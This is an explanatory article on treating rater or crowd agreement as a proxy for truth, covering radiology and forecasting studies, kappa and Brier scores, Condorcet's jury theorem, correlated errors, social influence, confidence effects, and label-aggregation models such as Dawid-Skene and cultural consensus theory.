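# Using Crowd Agreement as a Proxy for Truth When the Answer Cannot Be Checked

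## What it means to use agreement in place of a known answer

When nobody can look up the correct answer, people often gather several judgments and treat the most common one as correct. Radiologists do this routinely. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays for findings such as fractures, fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. They had no gold standard to check the readings against, so they divided each image's six readers into two panels of three and compared the panels' majority answers. On one image, two of a panel's three readers saw a heart of normal size, but changed their minds after the third measured it against the width of the chest. On another, both panels discussed whether air had leaked into the space around the lung. One panel decided it had and the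 other decided it hadn't, so at least one of them was wrong.

The ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known from a source other than the opinions being tested, such as a biopsy or an election result. A rater is any person or model that gives a judgment. A consensus answer is a single answer computed from many judgments, by majority vote, average, median or a statistical model. Using the consensus answer as a proxy means using it in place of the ground truth because the ground truth is missing, late or too costly.

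The crowd whose agreement stands in for the truth is often only a few people. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing the accuracy of AI tools that read eye images. The reference answers typically came from people who looked at the same images as the software. There was one grader for 17% of the datasets, two for 26%, and three or more for 25%. The number is unstated for the rest.

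### Three reasons the truth is missing

What "the majority was wrong" means depends on why nobody has the answer.

The answer to a forecasting question becomes known later, at a moment forecasters call the question's resolution. If a crowd votes yes or no on whether a bill will pass, the outcome shows whether the majority was right. Probabilities are harder to judge, because good 70% forecasts should miss three times in ten. A crowd that gives a 70% chance to an event that never happens hasn't clearly made a mistake. Its error becomes clear only over many questions, for instance if the events it puts at 70% happen half the time.

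Diagnoses and factual claims usually have a true answer already, but checking it takes money, time or a surgical procedure. For these questions, a wrong majority simply means that most raters gave an answer that a check would overturn. Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis*, had four dermatologists judge 204 skin lesions for a common skin cancer. Biopsies existed for 91 of the lesions, all of which the four dermatologists had unanimously called cancerous. The biopsies confirmed 88 and contradicted three, so the unanimous panel was wrong in about 3% of these cases. That figure covers only false alarms, because no lesion that all four had called harmless was biopsied.

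Many studies that try to measure how often majorities are wrong have no biopsy to check the answer against. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for eye damage from diabetes, first separately and then by discussing their disagreements until they reached one grade. The majority of the separate grades missed 11.9% of the cases graded moderate or worse after discussion. That is a large share for three specialists, but it was measured against a consensus of the same three people. They also discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so any mistake that all three made at the start stayed in the final grades.

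Some questions, such as whether a comment is offensive, may have no single right answer, but a vote still produces a label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts on social media, used the majority vote of three human raters as its ground truth. Majority votes among language models matched those labels well for clearly defined categories and less well for satire.

In such a case, a majority might be wrong because most raters misread the comment or the instructions and would withdraw their labels on a second look. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tests for this in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It counts a label as an error when nobody who gave it still stands by their explanation in a second round. A majority might also be wrong because the panel was the wrong one, and the people whose view matters would have voted differently. *From Ground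 Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which much of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual raters, and concludes that a single shared truth then becomes "less defensible". *Consistency is Key* (2023) suggests asking each rater the same question twice. If raters differ from one another but repeat their own answers, the question is probably subjective.

These situations can overlap within one set of images. When Duggan and colleagues looked at why their radiologists disagreed, they found that disagreements about fractures arose mostly because some readers had overlooked the break, which they accepted once another reader pointed it out. Disagreements about fluid in the lungs were mostly about where to draw the line between a trace and a finding. Looking more carefully settles the disagreements about fractures, but settling where to draw the line requires a decision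 about what the label should mean.

### Four uses of the proxy

People use crowd agreement in four main ways. The oldest is labeling datasets. The raters don't have to be human. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes using the majority vote of eleven language models as approximate ground truth for sorting texts into categories.

Organisations can also use agreement to score people. For example, if an organisation's questions take three years to resolve, it can judge its forecasters today by measuring how close each one's forecasts are to the crowd's.

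A newer use of agreement is to grade AI outputs. Several models, or many samples from one model, vote on an answer, and a strong majority is treated as a sign that the answer is right, though it can be a weak sign. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which models answered four-option, graduate-level science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, often gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in those cases the answer was wrong 48% of the time. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested polling on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy over a single sample, even with 25 times the computation.

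The remaining use is as a training reward. A developer samples a model many times on a question with no answer key, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and rewards the model for giving it. If that answer is wrong, the score is wrong, and training also makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

For each of these uses, how well do scores based on agreement match scores based on the truth, once someone knows it? And when does grading by agreement reward a common wrong answer over the correct one?

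### Reliability and validity

Statisticians distinguish between reliable judgments, on which raters agree, and valid judgments, which are correct. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity, because if raters contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. But agreement does not guarantee validity, since two observers, they write, "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

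Whether adding raters helps depends on the kind of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which pushes labels consistently in one direction. Adding raters tends to cancel random errors in a vote, given some conditions on the raters' skill and independence, but it does not cancel a systematic error that many of them share.

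Reliability and validity can differ widely. In an invented example, five raters label 100 scans as "disease" or "healthy". All five learned to read scans from the same textbook, and none of them recognises the disease in its early stage.

| Number of scans | Ground truth | What the five raters say | Consensus answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Disease, late stage | All five: disease | Disease | Yes |
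| 45 | Healthy | All five: healthy | Healthy | Yes |
| 20 | Disease, early stage | All five: healthy | Healthy | No |
| 5 | Healthy | Four: healthy; one: disease | Healthy | Yes |

All five raters agree on 95 of the 100 scans. The consensus answer is right on 80 of the 100 and misses 20 of the 50 patients who are ill. Checking the scans on which the raters disagree would not reveal these errors, because the majority is right on all five of those scans.

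### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. But people who guess also agree some of the time, and more often when there are few labels or when one label is very common. Artstein and Poesio describe a collection in which 95% of the utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the utterances, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

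Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance that two raters achieved and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the survey's worked example, two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests. Both say "statement" for 20 of them and "request" for 50, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Rater A used "statement" for 30% of the utterances and rater B for 40%. By chance, they would both say "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the raters' 70% agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Related measures,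 such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two raters.

The same calculation works for the five raters in the table. Suppose each is the lone dissenter on one of the five split scans. Any two raters then agree on 98 scans, and each says "disease" 31 times. Chance agreement is 0.31² + 0.69², or about 0.57, so kappa for every pair is about 0.95. On a widely used scale, anything above 0.8 counts as "almost perfect". If the 20 early-stage patients had actually been healthy, the consensus would be right on every scan, and kappa would still be 0.95. The formula doesn't use the ground truth, so a high kappa cannot rule out a shared error.

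Researchers have nonetheless treated a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee of quality. Reidsma and Carletta tested this assumption in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), using artificial data whose true labels they knew. They corrupted the labels in ways that human raters might, trained a neural network on the result, and tested it against both the corrupted and the true labels. Random mistakes did little harm because they contained no pattern for the network to learn. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score against the corrupted labels was too high. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8. They advise looking at the form the disagreement takes, which a single agreement figure doesn't show.

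Two panels of raters can each be reliable and still measure different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, re-examined 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for qualities such as fluency and relevance. Each panel's reliability was about 0.8 or more on most qualities, but the two panels' average ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.07). The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it. The panels also followed different procedures, since the experts saw one another's first-round scores before rating again. The comparison does not show which panel was right, but someone with only one panel's ratings would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

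Agreement among AI raters can also be falsely reassuring. For the task in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), models agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.6, roughly three times what a check against human readers supported. But the human readers were also an unreliable standard, since they agreed with one another at only 0.17.

Low agreement is more informative, at least as a warning. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six experienced dermatologists 190 skin images that a set of neural networks had consistently got wrong and 80 that every network had got right. The doctors' diagnoses matched the dataset's labels at a kappa of 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on the others. Their agreement with one another also fell, from 0.46 to 0.28, so a hospital without the labels would still have had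 some sign of trouble, though a weak one given how badly the diagnoses had failed.

### Scoring a probability

Kappa suits labels, but forecasts are probabilities, and the usual way to grade them is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark. Ding applied the same formula to GPT-4.1's agreement with itself, treating an answer repeated in 90% of samples as a forecast with a 90% chance of being right. The score on the science questions was 0.42, much worse than saying 50% every time.

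A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best average score only by reporting the probability they really believe. The Brier score is proper. For example, someone who believes rain is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and a worse score of 0.25 for saying 90%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a forecasting website, describes a sensible-looking rule that is not proper, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the true outcome. Under that rule, a person who knows that a fair die shows a six one time in six does better on average by saying 5% than by saying one in six.

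All of these rules need the outcome. Even the site's Peer score, which compares forecasters with one another, can't be calculated until the question resolves. Scoring a forecast sooner requires a substitute for the outcome, and using the crowd's own forecast as that substitute gives a proxy score.

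## Judging in advance whether a majority is likely to be right

Using the crowd's answer as a substitute for the truth makes sense only if the crowd is usually right. The classic argument that it will be is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the voters' mistakes are independent, so one voter's mistake gives no hint about whether another voter is wrong. Under these assumptions, a majority of a large group is more likely to be right than a majority of a small one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

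If nine voters are each independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right when at least five of them are. The chance that exactly j of the nine are right is C(9, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(9−j), where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j voters out of nine. The sum for j = 5 through 9 is 0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010, or about 73%. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

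By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is usually wrong. If each of the nine voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

The votes alone don't show whether the voters tend to be right or wrong. A 7–2 split is exactly as common among nine voters who are each right 60% of the time as among nine who are each right 40% of the time. But a unanimous vote is about 97% likely to be right in the first group and only about 3% likely in the second. Treating agreement as evidence therefore requires an outside reason to think the voters do better than chance.

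Testing the voters on similar questions with known answers can provide such a reason, but a good average score can hide a group of questions on which most people are wrong. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 topics to about 1,700 people online. On average, more than 100 people answered each question, without seeing anyone else's answer. On the multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time, the most popular answer was right 72% of the time. If the correct answer had clearly been each person's most likely choice on every question, crowds of that size would almost never have been wrong. On many of the questions the crowd got wrong, people were probably drawn to the same wrong answer.

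### Averages of numerical guesses

When the answer is a number, a crowd can average its guesses instead of voting. The best-known example is from 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a county fair. About 800 people entered. Simoiu and colleagues recount that the median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the true weight.

A short piece of algebra shows why averaging helps. Call the true value T, one person's guess x, and the average of all the guesses m. Each person's miss has two parts:

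x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Now average this over everyone in the crowd. The middle term disappears, because guesses above the average and guesses below it cancel out. The term on the left becomes the average individual error, measured as a squared distance from the truth. The first term on the right becomes the spread of the guesses around their own average (their variance), and the last term is the squared error of the crowd's average. Rearranging gives:

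crowd error = average individual error − spread

For example, if an ox weighs 1,200 pounds and two people guess 1,100 and 1,400, their squared errors are 10,000 and 40,000, which average 25,000. Their mean guess is 1,250, and each guess is 150 away from it, so the spread is 150 squared, or 22,500. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives 2,500, which is the square of the mean guess's 50-pound error.

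Since the spread can't be negative, the crowd's average is always at least as accurate as its members are on average. But this is true of any set of guesses, however bad, so it doesn't show that the crowd is close to the truth. If both people had guessed 500 pounds higher, the spread would still be 22,500, but the crowd would be off by 550 pounds. The spread is the only one of the three quantities that an observer can calculate without knowing the answer.

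### How many votes a group is worth

Condorcet's theorem assumes that raters err independently, but real raters often make the same mistakes, which reduces the precision of their average. The effective number of votes measures this loss as the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise.

Suppose there are k raters, each rater's error has variance v, and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho). A correlation of 0 means that there is no tendency to err together, and 1 means that the errors always move together. The variance of the average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv, divided by k². This simplifies to:

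variance of the average = (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For n independent raters, the variance of the average would be v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Dividing the top and bottom by k gives n = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). As k grows, (1 − ρ)/k shrinks towards zero, so n approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it.

| Correlation between errors | 9 raters are worth | 100 raters are worth | Upper limit |
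|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 votes | 100 votes | None |
| 0.1 | 5.0 votes | 9.2 votes | 10 votes |
| 0.2 | 3.5 votes | 4.8 votes | 5 votes |
| 0.5 | 1.8 votes | 2.0 votes | 2 votes |

Even a modest correlation between raters limits how much additional raters can help. At a correlation of 0.2, going from nine raters to 100 adds little more than one independent vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine language models and found that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

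The five invented raters who learned to read scans from the same textbook are a more extreme case. Each is wrong on 21 of the 100 scans, and any two are wrong together on 20, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.94 and the five count as 1.05 independent votes.

This calculation requires the correct answers, because nobody can correlate errors without knowing which answers are wrong. An organisation would have to estimate ρ from a sample of questions that someone has checked, and hope that raters make similar mistakes on the unchecked ones. The formula also assumes that every pair of raters is equally correlated, and it describes only how much an average varies, so it misses a systematic error such as every rater overestimating by 10%.

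### Jurors who share the same evidence

Raters can make the same mistakes without speaking to one another. Dietrich and List (2004) point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption treats each juror's vote as a separate signal of whether the defendant is guilty. But jurors all hear the same witnesses and see the same documents, so guilt or innocence affects their votes only through that shared evidence.

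Dietrich and List show that as a jury of this kind grows, its verdict converges on whatever the evidence suggests. Its accuracy therefore can't rise above the chance that the evidence points the right way.

Suppose the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, and each juror has an 80% chance of voting the way it points. A single juror is right 74% of the time: 0.9 × 0.8 for cases with good evidence, plus 0.1 × 0.2 for cases in which the juror misreads misleading evidence. The majority of a nine-person jury is right about 88% of the time, and that of a very large jury 90% of the time. If the jurors were each right 74% of the time and fully independent, a majority of nine would be right 94% of the time, and a majority of a very large jury would almost always be right.

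Adding jurors corrects individual misreadings, but getting past 90% requires new evidence. The same applies to a panel of radiologists who all look at one X-ray. If a fracture isn't visible from that angle, adding another radiologist won't help, but taking a second image might.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that this reflects a general tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. In the example, the jurors' votes are independent only when cases with good evidence and cases with misleading evidence are considered separately. But in the misleading cases each juror is right only 20% of the time, which violates the assumption that jurors do better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups rests on unjustified premises, but that the milder claim that larger groups are more reliable still holds. That claim applies to reliability over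 many questions. In the misleading cases, a larger jury is more likely to convict an innocent defendant or acquit a guilty one.

### When people see one another's guesses

People in a crowd often know what others have said. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how this affects the crowd's accuracy. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders were officially registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average guess on two of the questions, everyone's guesses on another two, and no new information on the remaining two. The students earned money for getting close to the truth and had no incentive to conform.

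The first guesses, which everyone made alone, were skewed. The true number of murders was 198 and the median guess was 170, but a few very high guesses raised the mean to 838. Across all the questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess only 21% of the time. This is consistent with the crowd-error identity, because a few very large errors also inflate the average individual error. Lorenz and colleagues therefore took logarithms of the guesses, which stops very high ones from dominating. On that scale, the mean was closer than an individual's first guess 77% of the time.

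When students could see what others had guessed, the spread of the guesses shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more guess on each side of the middle to capture it than in groups without this information. The students became more confident relative to those who had not seen others' guesses.

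Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual students had improved and earned more as a result. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues agreed in their *Reply to Farrell* (2011) that this was expected. If the crowd error stays the same and the spread falls, the average individual error must also fall under the identity. They were concerned about an outsider who consults the group afterwards, finds confident people whose answers still differ, and assumes that the truth must lie between those answers, when it is often near the edge of the range.

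Both sides have a point, and later work supports Farrell on individuals. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) re-analysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, including the one by Lorenz and colleagues. The spread of answers fell in 90% of the trials. In most settings, people who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose average had become less accurate. The exception was groups in which a central person had far more influence than the rest. When the average in those groups became less accurate, people who changed their answers were about as likely to get worse as to improve.

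In Pilgrim and Becker's model, people repeatedly replace their own guess with a weighted mix of their own and other people's. If everyone has equal influence, the guesses converge on the original average, so the group agrees much more without its average getting any closer to the truth. The average moves only if some people have more influence than others and their opinions differ from the rest. Whether the move improves accuracy depends on who the influential people are. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, less accurate clinicians revised their answers more than accurate ones did. This gave the accurate clinicians more weight, and diagnoses improved.

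The distribution of first guesses also affects whether a group does better when some members have more influence than others. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Unequal influence made groups more accurate when a few of the first guesses were wildly high, but less accurate when the guesses were roughly symmetrical. A few extreme guesses can distort a plain average, whereas a group that listens mostly to one member will usually be listening to someone less extreme.

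In the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, some participants saw the most popular answers so far before they gave their own, and the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 72% to 67%. Bad starts seem to have caused the drop. The first three people to answer a question never saw anyone else's response, so whether they began well or badly was luck. After a bad start, crowds that saw the most popular answers didn't recover, but crowds that saw only the three latest answers, or three very confident ones, did. Those crowds were about as accurate overall as people who saw no answers.

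Contact between raters can improve their answers, so an organisation that only wants good answers may be right to encourage it. But contact also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because some of the agreement comes from people copying one another.

### Questions that mislead most people

A crowd whose members answer separately can still be wrong if the question has a tempting wrong answer. In American football betting, for example, bookmakers set a "point spread", a handicap for the stronger team. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than seven. A fair spread makes bets on either team equally likely to win, so knowing which team is better isn't enough to pick the winning bet.

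In a season-long experiment reported in *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011), fans bet more than $20,000 on professional games. The spreads disadvantaged the favourites, so a wise crowd would have bet mostly on the underdogs. The fans bet mostly on the favourites, even when they knew the spreads were unfair, and this bias grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their trust in intuition.

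The crowd did much better when fans were asked to estimate the difference in points between the two teams. Their predictions were then unbiased and more accurate. They evidently knew enough to judge the games, but asking them to choose a side seems to have brought to mind the easier question of who would win.

People can be confident even when most of them are wrong, so confidence may not reveal when a majority is wrong. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave 41 students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions, including many that he expected to mislead them. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. A clear majority chose the correct answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13. On those 13, the students were right only 23% of the time, but their average confidence was 69%.

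On the 35 questions that the majority got right, students' confidence had a correlation of 0.47 with correctness. On the 13 that the majority got wrong, the correlation was −0.24, so students tended to be surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Students also gave the popular answer faster, whether or not it was right.

This makes it risky to settle a disagreement by deferring to whoever is most confident. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested that rule on people who had separately judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area. He then paired them only for the analysis and, for each item, took the more confident member's answer.

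| Items | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 82.5% correct | 85.9% correct | 79.3% correct |
| Majority wrong | 26.6% correct | 19.9% correct | 31.9% correct |

Choosing the more confident member's answer was more accurate than relying on the pair's better member on items most people got right, but less accurate on items most people got wrong. On those items, the best policy would have been to follow the less confident member. The same happens with general knowledge. When two people disagree, the more confident one is probably right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

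Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a shared stock of associations. Someone answering a question recalls a few, picks the answer most of them support, and feels confident if they all support the same one. If most of these associations favour Sydney, most people will choose Sydney and feel surer than those who choose Canberra. Confidence then adds little information about whether the majority is right, because the same associations produce both the majority and its confidence.

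These experiments deliberately included many misleading items, so they don't show how common such questions are. Using a more ordinary sample of questions, Koriat asked 60 students which of two randomly paired European countries was larger. When students were compared in pairs, the more confident student's answer was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the more accurate student in each pair. Of the 87 country pairs that at least one student got wrong, the students who were right were more confident on 78, and those who were wrong were more confident on nine. Confidence is therefore a useful guide on average, but it can fail even on randomly chosen questions.

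Discussion can make the problem worse. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found that discussion made groups more accurate where individuals did better than chance, and less accurate where individuals did worse.

### Warning signs

The British Psychological Society reports that, after Koriat's 2012 experiments, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked whether any cues could identify in advance the problems a crowd will get wrong. There's no general test, but an organisation can look for conditions under which agreement is weak evidence. It can make these checks without knowing the correct answer, though they won't reveal what that answer is.

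A common source is the easiest cause of shared error to look for. Raters can say what they relied on, and if ten analysts all cite one report, their agreement mostly shows that they read it the same way. Shared training or a single photograph can also be a common source, though a less visible one. A useful check is to add raters who have different information, such as doctors who have examined the patient when the others have seen only the scan. If the two groups agree, a fault in one source is less likely to be the explanation. If they disagree, adding more people to either group won't show which is right.

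A tempting intuitive answer is harder to spot, because the people who choose it feel that they know the answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a study of groups that exchanged answers anonymously, distinguishes a question's difficulty from its "trickiness", the likelihood that people will answer it confidently but wrongly. Group accuracy depended strongly on trickiness. People may hesitate over a merely difficult question or give several different answers, which at least warns an observer, but they can answer a tricky question quickly, confidently and nearly unanimously.

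An observer can ask the question in another form and check whether the answers agree. The football fans' bets and score estimates implied different views of the games, and that conflict was visible before anyone played. Someone who knows the subject can also look for an easier question that people might be answering by mistake, such as which Australian city is the most famous. Methods that try to overturn a misleading majority need extra information too, such as what each person expects the others to say.

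The last thing to check is whether the raters saw one another's answers. This should be easy to find out from the organisation that collected them, though published datasets don't always record it. The best protection is to have everyone answer alone first and to keep those answers, even if a discussion follows. Comparing the two rounds then shows how much of the final agreement existed before the discussion. If only the final answers survive, their order can still help, since a long run of identical answers after a few early ones may mean that later raters were following the first.

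## Combining several people's labels into one

The simplest way to combine labels that several people have separately given an item is to take a majority vote. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting implicitly treats the raters as equally reliable and independent of one another.

If some raters are better than others, their votes should count for more. Suppose six people judge whether an email is spam. One is right 90% of the time and the other five are each right 60% of the time. If spam and genuine email are equally common and the raters' mistakes are independent, the best weight for each vote is:

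weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

With natural logarithms, the best rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has a weight of 0.41. The five weaker votes add up to 2.03, so if those raters all disagree with the best rater, the best rater is still slightly more likely to be right. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite label.

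These weights depend on each rater's accuracy, but measuring accuracy seems to require the correct labels, which nobody has. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

### Estimating the labels and the raters together

The best-known solution comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which dealt with errors in patient records. The model gives each rater an error table, which lists how often the rater gives each possible label for each true label. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, fills in the error tables from that guess, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

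In an invented example, four raters label five emails. A simple first guess for each email is the share of raters who chose "spam", which Raykar and colleagues also use as their first guess.

| Email | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | First guess: chance of spam | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spam | Spam | Spam | Genuine | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | Spam | Spam | Genuine | Spam | 75% | 67% |
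| 3 | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine | Spam | 25% | 8% |
| 4 | Genuine | Spam | Genuine | Genuine | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | Spam | Spam | Genuine | Genuine | 50% | 67% |

The next step is to estimate the error tables. The first guesses add up to 2.5 spam emails, which leaves 2.5 genuine ones. Rater A said "spam" for emails 1, 2 and 5, whose chances of being spam add up to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.0. Rater A therefore caught an estimated 2.0 / 2.5 = 80% of the spam. Rater A said "genuine" for emails 3 and 4, whose chances of being genuine add up to 1.5, so the estimate for genuine emails is 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%. The same sums for the other raters give:

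| Rater | Spam labelled as spam | Genuine email labelled as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 90% |
| D | 40% | 60% |

The last step of the round is to recalculate the labels. Email 5 was a tie, with A and B saying "spam" and C and D saying "genuine". Half of the emails are spam according to the first guess, so each calculation starts with 0.5 and multiplies it by the chance of each rater's answer:

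- If the email is spam: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1512
- If it is genuine: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.0756

The first number is twice the second, so the email now has a two-thirds chance of being spam. Rater D's label does not affect this result, because D says "spam" for 40% of the spam and 40% of the genuine emails. Emails 2 and 5 differ only in D's vote, so they now have the same chance of being spam.

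A second round raises email 5's chance of being spam to about 81% without any new labels. Some of that extra confidence is unjustified, because the model estimates nine numbers (two for each rater, plus the overall share of spam) from only 20 votes. Real uses need many more items, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that the number of labels required grows with the number of raters and with the square of the number of categories.

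With good estimates, the method can overrule a majority. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two raters choose category 1 and a third, more accurate rater chooses category 2. Category 1 applies to only 20% of items. The chance that the majority is right is 11%, and it would be only 34% even if the two categories were equally common.

The error tables also make biased raters' labels useful, even though those raters would score poorly on simple accuracy. If someone calls almost everything spam, their "spam" label provides little evidence, but their "genuine" label provides strong evidence.

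### Estimating competence from agreement alone

Anthropologists face the same problem when they ask people in an unfamiliar culture about plants or diseases, because they don't know the answers or who is well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed what became known as cultural consensus theory, which uses how often people's answers match to estimate both the answers and how much each person knows. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

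In the theory, a person's competence, D, is the share of questions to which they know the answer. They guess the rest. Two people give matching answers when both know the answer, or by luck when at least one of them is guessing. For true-or-false questions, this gives:

match rate = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

Rearranging gives D₁D₂ = 2 × match rate − 1. One pair of people provides one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to solve for either competence. Three people provide three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the first and second people match on 86% of questions, the first and third on 72.5%, and the second and third on 70%. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.81, so the first person's competence is 0.9. The others are 0.8 and 0.5. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*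 makes the same point about doctors, whose error rates can be worked out by comparing three or more independent observers but not by comparing only two.

Romney and colleagues tested the theory on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. Estimates of the students' competence based on agreement correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the real answer key. Weighting the students' answers by competence gave the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions. Even four students, two of them weak, were enough to get 37 right.

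The average competence was 0.54 when estimated from agreement but 0.49 when estimated from the key. Shared mistakes would produce a gap in that direction, because two people who make the same mistake look as if they both know the answer. The method got one question wrong, and it did so because most of the students agreed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, when he was called Douglas. Romney and colleagues write that "we can never guard against such errors completely".

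The theory assumes that everyone's answers relate to a single shared answer key, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally competent on every question. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that the third assumption could fail quite badly without doing much harm. The first is more important, and we can partly test it with the data. If there is one key, differences in competence should explain most of the pattern of matches, and factor analysis, a statistical technique, can check whether a single factor does so.

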